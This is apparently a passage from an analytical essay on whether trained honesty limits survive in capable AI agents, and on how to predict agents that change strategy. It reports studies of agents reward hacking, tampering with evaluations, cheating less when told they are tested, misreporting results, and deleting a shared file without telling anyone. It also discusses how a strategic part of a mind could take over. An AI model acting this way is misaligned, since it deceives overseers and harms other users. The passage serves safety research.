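Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to give an AI such a desire. He asks whether punishing deceptive motives and rewarding helpful ones would do it, and answers "maybe, maybe not". When another commenter asked for a concrete story in which it works, he described someone who burns a hand on a stove and then finds the thought of touching it unpleasant. Wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, so the thought of wanting to touch it becomes unpleasant too, and the person now has a desire about their own desires.

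The critic answered that deception takes many forms, unlike touching a stove, which is one simple action. An AI with a set of trained aversions would first have to work out what they have in common. To do that, it would have to notice that something was blocking its thoughts and investigate, as the AI in Soares's story does. The critic expects it to treat the aversions as obstacles rather than as guidance about what to value.

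Byrnes questioned this expectation. Honesty and the task each make the other harder, so he saw no general reason why the AI would sacrifice honesty rather than the task. The critic thought it would, because a concrete goal is easier to train than a prohibition. Designers can reward steps towards a working product, but to discourage deception they have to penalize a large and varied class of behaviour, and in practice they would penalize only the examples they can recognize. The critic therefore expected the AI to develop a coherent desire for the product and a collection of reflexes about deception, few of which would survive once the AI reflected on them.

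A third participant asked why better training data couldn't overcome this difference, since people learn to be honest and "write poetry" is also a narrow target. The reply was that the number of possible categories is enormous. With only 20 possible actions, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to divide them into permitted and forbidden. Labelling ten of the actions still leaves 1,024 ways to classify the other ten, and the training process's own tendencies determine which one the AI learns.

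Counting categories doesn't favour the task over the prohibition, however, because the same arithmetic applies to dividing outcomes into successes and failures. Byrnes himself mentions a better reason for the asymmetry, which is that operators can punish only the deception they detect. Punishing an AI for deceiving people therefore also punishes it for getting caught, and an AI that learned "don't get caught" would do at least as well in training as one that learned "don't deceive". An AI trained to make progress in the laboratory has no such alternative to learn if the experiments themselves reveal whether a product works.

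In his last reply, Byrnes agreed that much could go wrong and suggested that the critic might be sensing a more general difference between reward and punishment. An agent that finds success rewarding will enjoy thinking about how to succeed, so it will do more of it. But if it finds deception unpleasant to think about, it will also dislike checking its plans for deception and avoid doing so. People similarly avoid looking for flaws in their own ideas. An agent might learn a habit of checking anyway, or designers might reward it for honesty as well as punish it for deception. Byrnes would prefer to find the AI's concept of itself inside the network and change its desires directly, but has no plan for doing that.

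An endorsed desire also brings a new risk. If an AI's idea of helpfulness is slightly wrong and its operators try to correct it, the AI may think it over and refuse. Byrnes agrees, and says the same is true of any endorsed desire that doesn't include a desire to accept correction. Another commenter argued that an AI has to understand itself and its operators quite well before it can hold a stable desire to be honest, but that this understanding also makes it dangerous if the desire turns out wrong. Byrnes thinks that simpler, unexamined aversions could keep a less capable AI safe in the meantime, since such an AI would also be easier to contain.

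### One strategic part among many

In Soares's story, ordinary habits combine to override a limit. "Wildfire of strategicness", an essay written under the name TsviBT, describes an imagined mind that could achieve many difficult things but doesn't push strongly for any of them. One part of that mind then starts to pursue a distant outcome strategically, choosing actions in any available domain according to how they would affect the long-term future.

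The strategic part of the mind can better achieve its goals by using the other parts. If the mind contains a model of people and a programming ability, the strategic part can use the model to predict what people will do and the programming ability to write software for its plan. Each part it recruits helps it recruit more. The other parts don't resist because they don't push strongly for anything. To stop the strategic part from taking over, they would have to anticipate the ways it could do so, and a mind that knew those ways would already contain much of the knowledge a takeover needs.

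TsviBT describes the argument as far from watertight and suggests one way it could fail, which is that minds selected for creativity may also have been selected to prevent any one part from taking over. Commenters raised several other objections:

- **The parts may differ from the whole.** A mind can lack strong goals overall while some of its parts push hard for particular things, and those parts could resist. TsviBT accepted this as a good point, but still expects most minds to have separable parts that a newcomer could use, much as a car has parts that store and release energy. If a mind were too tangled for that, the newcomer could use its abilities only in the way an outside user does.
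- **The essay gives no mechanism.** One commenter suggested that a part with goals might simply connect two other parts that together can act on them. TsviBT broadly agreed and wrote a longer scenario with many parts, but called it deficient because it didn't make clear what properties the strategic part has at the start.
- **The historical parallels are loose.** A commenter suggested office politics spreading through an organization, a student who adopts an ambitious ideology, and a computer virus. TsviBT replied that people who join such movements usually pursue their aims through a fairly narrow set of channels.

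The argument also assumes that a part of the agent already pursues distant outcomes and can act in any domain. The case for expecting learned optimizers of that kind in a strategy-switching mechanism is weak. A part can also recruit others only through the connections it has. Wen and colleagues' controller can send a reasoner four fixed instructions, so it has few ways to recruit other parts. A controller that can call any tool and write its own instructions has far more ways to do so.

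### Wrapper minds

A wrapper mind is one whose knowledge and skills all serve a single goal that never changes. The alternative is a mind built from many learned heuristics that each keep some influence on its choices. An aversion to deception could last as one of those heuristics, but in a wrapper mind it would last only if it were part of the goal or helped achieve it.

Two participants in an online debate disagreed about whether training tends to produce wrapper minds, which are organized around a fixed goal. They discussed a boat-racing program that has picked up a habit of circling in a lagoon. The participant who thought training does tend to produce such minds argued that if it rewards only winning, it would favour runs with smaller circles, which lose less time, until the habit disappeared. The same pressure would shape whatever part of the program invents new heuristics. That part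 could improve only at inventing ones that win races, because training would reward nothing else. On this argument, a very capable program would end up organized around something close to what its training rewarded.

The critic replied that the habit is in the network's weights and stays there until training overwrites it. The habit also affects what the program experiences, because a rule that steers left in the lagoon keeps the boat there, which triggers the rule again. The program therefore collects experience of circling and little of racing. Training could eventually remove every habit that doesn't help, but in practice it stops before then. If each round of training made circling 1% less likely than before, circling would still be 37% as likely as it was originally after 100 rounds, and less than 1% as likely after 500.

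The critic also suggested that a program with memory could practise its circles within a race and then win, and the reward would strengthen the practised version. The defender doubted that a program would learn to practise, since better circles earn no extra reward, while training improves its racing both within a race and from one race to the next. He said he would have to rethink his position if networks quickly learned to improve by their own standards during a single run. The slot-machine networks that Demski discussed do improve during a run, but by the standard that training rewarded, so they don't settle the question.

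One writer proposes an intermediate view, in which heuristics combine into subagents, and these combine into larger subagents that are more clearly directed at goals. A low-level aversion might then still influence routine choices but lose that influence when a higher-level subagent plans something new.

Even if the defender is right, whether a trained limit holds depends on what the single goal contains. An agent that maximizes log(A) + log(B), where B is honesty, is a wrapper mind because it has one fixed utility function, yet it never stops caring about honesty. The limit is at risk when training leaves honesty outside the goal, as a reflex that interferes with pursuing it. Soares's argument applies whenever an agent's trained aversion covers less than its general habits can reach, whether or not the agent is a wrapper mind.

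### Testing how far a trained limit carries over

Experiments could measure how broadly a trained limit applies. Researchers could train a model to give honest advice to people who face dilemmas, then test how it behaves when it faces a dilemma itself. If it becomes more honest there too, training has taught it something that carries over to a different role. That would be some encouragement for Byrnes, who needs training to produce a general concern for honesty, though a model can behave well on a test without having a desire that it would keep after reflecting on it.

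If the model instead becomes more honest only in cases like those it trained on, that would fit Soares's fourth step, in which the aversion works only on the forms that training covered.

Neither result would test the central claim of *Deep Deceptiveness*. In the story, the limit holds until it blocks something the AI is trying to do, and the AI then defeats the limit in its efforts to remove the blockage. To test that, researchers would need tasks where the honest route fails or takes much longer, and where the model has the time and tools to find another. They would also need to give the same training to models of increasing ability, because Soares predicts that a limit that holds in a weak model will fail in a stronger one.

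A trained limit can also fail in a context where training never affected the model's behavior. The model can then deceive people there without having to work around its honesty training, which is a different failure from the one Soares describes. Researchers could distinguish the two failures by placing a model in an unfamiliar context and varying only whether honesty interferes with its task. A model whose honesty training never reached that context might mislead people in both conditions, for instance by overstating what it had checked. If general problem-solving is overriding the limit, the model should be honest when honesty doesn't interfere with the task and, when it does, become deceptive after it starts trying to get past the obstacle.

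## Predicting an agent that can change strategy

Someone who has to rely on an agent usually can't run experiments like these first. They can try to predict what it will do from its goal, from its past behaviour, or from the triggers that make it change method. How well each approach works depends on the agent. Consider three:

- A chess engine searches through possible moves and plays the one with the highest score.
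- A heating controller turns on a boiler when its sensor reads below 19°C. If the reading hasn't risen after 30 minutes, it turns on an electric heater instead.
- A language-model agent has to write a program that passes a set of tests. One test is faulty, so no correct program can pass them all.

### Predicting from the goal

Anyone who knows that a strong chess engine is playing to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, even if they can't predict its moves. The prediction still holds if the engine changes plans, because it chooses the new plan to win too. The observer has to know the engine's goal, roughly what options it has, and that it is good at choosing among them. Even then, the observer can't tell from the goal how long the engine will think about a move or which of two winning moves it will play.

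The heating controller behaves as if its goal were to keep the room warm, as long as its rules suit the conditions. If a lamp warms the sensor, the boiler and the heater can both stay off even when the room is freezing.

The language-model agent is hard to predict because its goal is hard to know. The goals "write a correct program" and "pass the tests" lead to different behaviour only when a test is faulty, which is also when the agent's usual method stops working. An agent's aim can be unclear even after it has cheated. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR concluded that agents which had cheated together on a security test seemed to be trying mainly to understand the automatic scorer rather than steal the answers.

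### Whether a small part of a mind fixes its effects

Predictions based on an agent's goal would be much more reliable if an identifiable part of the agent kept that goal fixed. TsviBT (2023) asks whether minds have such a part, in an essay on what determines a mind's effects. The question is about final effects because a mind may later reverse its intermediate steps. If a small part of the mind determines those final effects, a forecaster can study that part and ignore changes in the mind's methods.

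Some answers are true but useless. All of a mind's components and surroundings together determine what it does, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone what to examine or change. Running the mind and watching the results works only if one can check every case, and there are too many cases even for a program that sorts lists. TsviBT therefore looks for a part that meets these conditions:

- It is small, yet it settles the mind's final effects so thoroughly that the other details stop mattering.
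- It stays the same when the mind modifies itself, and no other part overrides it or wears it down.
- Someone outside the mind can use it to choose the effects, so it has to concern the kinds of things that person cares about. Individual neurons don't qualify.
- That person can know that it has this role.

A follow-up essay, TsviBT's *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, gives the example of a utility function in an idealized, all-powerful agent. Replacing the function changes what the agent brings about, but only because the rest of the agent correctly predicts the results of its actions and searches for the best one.

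A forecaster doesn't need to fully understand the supporting parts. We can know that a theorem prover will reach only conclusions that follow from its axioms without knowing what those conclusions will be. If someone swapped the scores a chess engine gives to winning and losing, we could predict that it would try to lose, but not how.

TsviBT admits that there may be no such part, and thinks that humans don't have one, at least not yet. One critic doubts that the question has a clean general answer, and compares it to asking what determines the course of an ecosystem or the development of an embryo. The critic adds that designing one system that behaves predictably is often easier than working out what an arbitrary system will do. TsviBT agrees that there may be no answer that covers every mind, but considers the comparisons poor because a mind, unlike an ecosystem, can aim itself.

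That reply gives a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't help a forecaster today because researchers haven't identified a part that meets these conditions in any current language model. A trained limit on an agent's methods may fail the second condition if problem-solving can erode the limit.

### Predicting from the record

You can predict an agent's behaviour from its past behaviour without knowing how it works, provided that future situations resemble past ones. A chess engine's results over thousands of games are a good guide to its next result under the same time limit. But if a boiler worked all winter, the heating controller's record from that winter contains no evidence about what the controller does when the boiler fails.

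A language-model agent's record can mislead in the same way because it consists mostly of successes. Suppose an agent fails at first on 2% of its tasks, and turns to an unwanted method after 0.5% of those failures. Over 10,000 tasks, it will fail 200 times and use the unwanted method about once. If it then attempts 10,000 harder tasks and fails at first on half of them, it will use the unwanted method about 25 times, even though it is no more likely to do so after any given failure.

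That tendency may also grow as tasks get harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested agents on multi-step tasks and looked for exploits, such as altering the measure of success or skipping the task and writing in the answer. Models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses this behaviour only while the model can still solve the task honestly.

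### Two hundred failures

If the agent has a 0.5% chance of using the unwanted method on each failed attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it uses the method at least once in 200 attempts is about 63%. The chance that it avoids the method every time is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Real attempts often affect each other or share a cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. Some agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. When those submissions included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents cheated, compared with 4% when the submissions were all honest.

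The table shows how much the relation between attempts matters. The average rate over many agents or attempts is 0.5% in the first three cases, but in the last case it is 0.5% only until the first use.

| How the attempts are related | Chance that an agent uses the method at least once in 200 failures | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 63% | 1 |
| One agent in 200 always uses the method, and the others never do | 0.5% | 1 |
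| The agent tries its methods in a fixed order and reaches this one at every 200th failure | 100% | 1 |
| After the first use, each later attempt has a 94% chance of repeating it | 63% | About 70 |

The same average rate can therefore occur with almost any chance of at least one incident. When one use encourages others, the chance of a first incident stays the same, but its consequences can be far greater. The last row shows an extreme case, applying Vaid's figure to every later attempt. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

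Dependence can also carry over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had included no earlier submissions. When a new agent took over with only written notes from the first, 39% cheated. Starting each attempt in a fresh conversation may therefore remove much of the dependence.

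Failure can make agents cheat more often. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when they had no earlier work to look at. If a rate of 0.5% per attempt rose to 2% after the first 100 failures, the chance of at least one incident in 200 attempts would be 92%.

Even a long run of failures in which an agent never uses the unwanted method provides limited reassurance. An agent with a 1.5% chance of using that method after each failure has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 independent failures without using it. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with similar confidence, a forecaster needs to see about 3,000 failures in which the agent never uses the method.

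### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one of them, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. These are some of the results:

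| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, so greater capability evidently doesn't have to bring more cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from tests of hacking skill. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. The paper suggests that training methods strongly influence a model's tendency to cheat when it can.

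Neither comparison can separate capability from disposition. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in both, and a more capable model may cheat less because it gets stuck less often. To measure disposition, researchers would have to compare models on tasks that all of them fail.

The average also doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. These two patterns call for very different predictions. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for imprecision to explain.

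How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios and in none of the 84 cases where Vaid showed it a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% on another set of tasks. A forecaster who had only one of these results could have expected Opus 5.5 to cheat almost never or nearly a third of the time.

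Some models also behave differently when told they are being tested. Peralice added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. But if a model can recognize a test without being told, its test results may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

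Graders can miss cheating too. Peralice at first thought some of Fable 5.2's runs had been flagged by mistake, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest, but the numbers in its code turned out to differ from those it had reported. AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that minor cheating is a warning about how a model will behave when the stakes are higher. This is plausible if the same disposition produces both behaviours. Faisal mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But cheating rates on ordinary tasks can't show how a model's behaviour changes as the stakes rise.

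### Predicting from the triggers

To predict an agent from its triggers, an observer has to know what condition sets off each one, how the agent detects that condition, and what the agent does next. For the heating controller, the observer needs to know a temperature, a timer and two responses, and can then predict even its mistakes, such as staying off when a lamp warms the sensor. For the chess engine, an observer who knows the rules for using its clock may be able to predict when it will stop searching, but predicting its move requires repeating much of its search.

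Nobody has a complete list of the cues that lead a language model to change strategy, but experiments can identify some of them. In Vaid's study, 44% of agents cheated when their instructions included a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 6% when it was left out. An observer who knew only the agents' task and the rule against cheating would have had little reason to expect such a large difference.

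Signals inside the network may give earlier warning of a change in strategy. Confidence is one candidate, though it only weakly predicts when a model will stop reasoning. Another is the model's internal representations of emotions, which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used its activations to find a direction, or steering vector, for each emotion, including "desperate" and "calm". They don't claim that the model feels these emotions.

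They then tracked the "desperate" direction while the model worked on a programming task with an unrealistic time limit. The task was to add up lists of numbers, but for the longest list even the fastest general method took about five times too long. The numbers in each test list happened to be evenly spaced, so a simple formula gave their sum immediately. A program that used the formula after checking only some of the numbers would pass the tests, but could give wrong answers for other lists.

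In the reported run, the signal was low at first and rose as attempts failed. It was high when the model considered the formula and decided to use it, and it fell after the tests passed. One would expect this pattern if the signal helped cause the change of method, but a single run can't establish that it did.

The researchers therefore steered the model on seven impossible programming tasks, in which it could either admit the task was impossible or cheat. The steering strengths below are fractions of the typical size of the model's activations.

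| Direction | Cheating rate at −0.1 | Cheating rate at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | About 5% | About 70% |
| "Calm" | About 65% | About 10% |

On the list task, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering. Adding the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. In the researchers' example, the model's writing showed no visible emotion when the direction was added, so someone who read only its reasoning could have missed the warning.

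These directions can influence the choice of method. To test whether they are also useful for prediction, researchers would need to record the signal after each failure in many unsteered runs, then check whether it predicts cheating on the next attempt better than a count of failures does.

A forecaster who knows what reliably triggers a change of strategy might still be unable to predict what the agent will do instead. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes a case where the "desperate" pattern became active after Claude had used much of its computing budget. The model responded by working more efficiently, a change its users would welcome. The forecaster would also have to know which methods are available and what makes the model prefer one to another.

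### What a forecaster should measure

The most useful measurements come from situations that make an agent change method, and the first of these is failure. Researchers can give an agent tasks that it will fail, including impossible ones, and measure how often it turns to an unwanted method after each successive failure. They should calculate this rate per failure, not per task, and let the agent see its earlier attempts if it will see them in use. If the rate rises with each failure, an average over short runs will underestimate the risk in long ones.

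The second is the loss of the agent's usual method. Disconnecting the boiler reveals the heating controller's other rule. A chess engine that normally plays its opening moves from a stored list must search for them if someone deletes the list. Researchers could take away one of a language model's tools or make the ordinary solution impossible. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models on a simple sorting task, using 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and instructions. The agents often tampered with the evaluation when the task was impossible, even if their instructions prohibited it.

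Researchers should also block the unwanted method and see what the agent tries next. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit lowered the exploit rate from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. Those tasks are safer as a result, but the agents may be just as ready to use an exploit as before, and a new environment may contain one that nobody has blocked.

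Each test should also have a version that gives the agent as few signs as possible that it is being tested. If the two versions produce different rates, the forecaster should put less weight on the agent's record in obvious tests.

The third measurement is how the agent responds to different time limits. Suppose an honest method takes an hour and a shortcut takes a minute. Researchers could give the agent two hours in some runs and 30 minutes in others, and tell it the limit each time. An agent that weighs the time each method needs might take the shortcut only when it has 30 minutes. An agent with a fixed trigger, such as three failures in a row, would take it equally often under both limits. If an agent takes the shortcut more often when the instructions mention a deadline, even one that leaves ample time for the honest method, the mention itself is probably a trigger.
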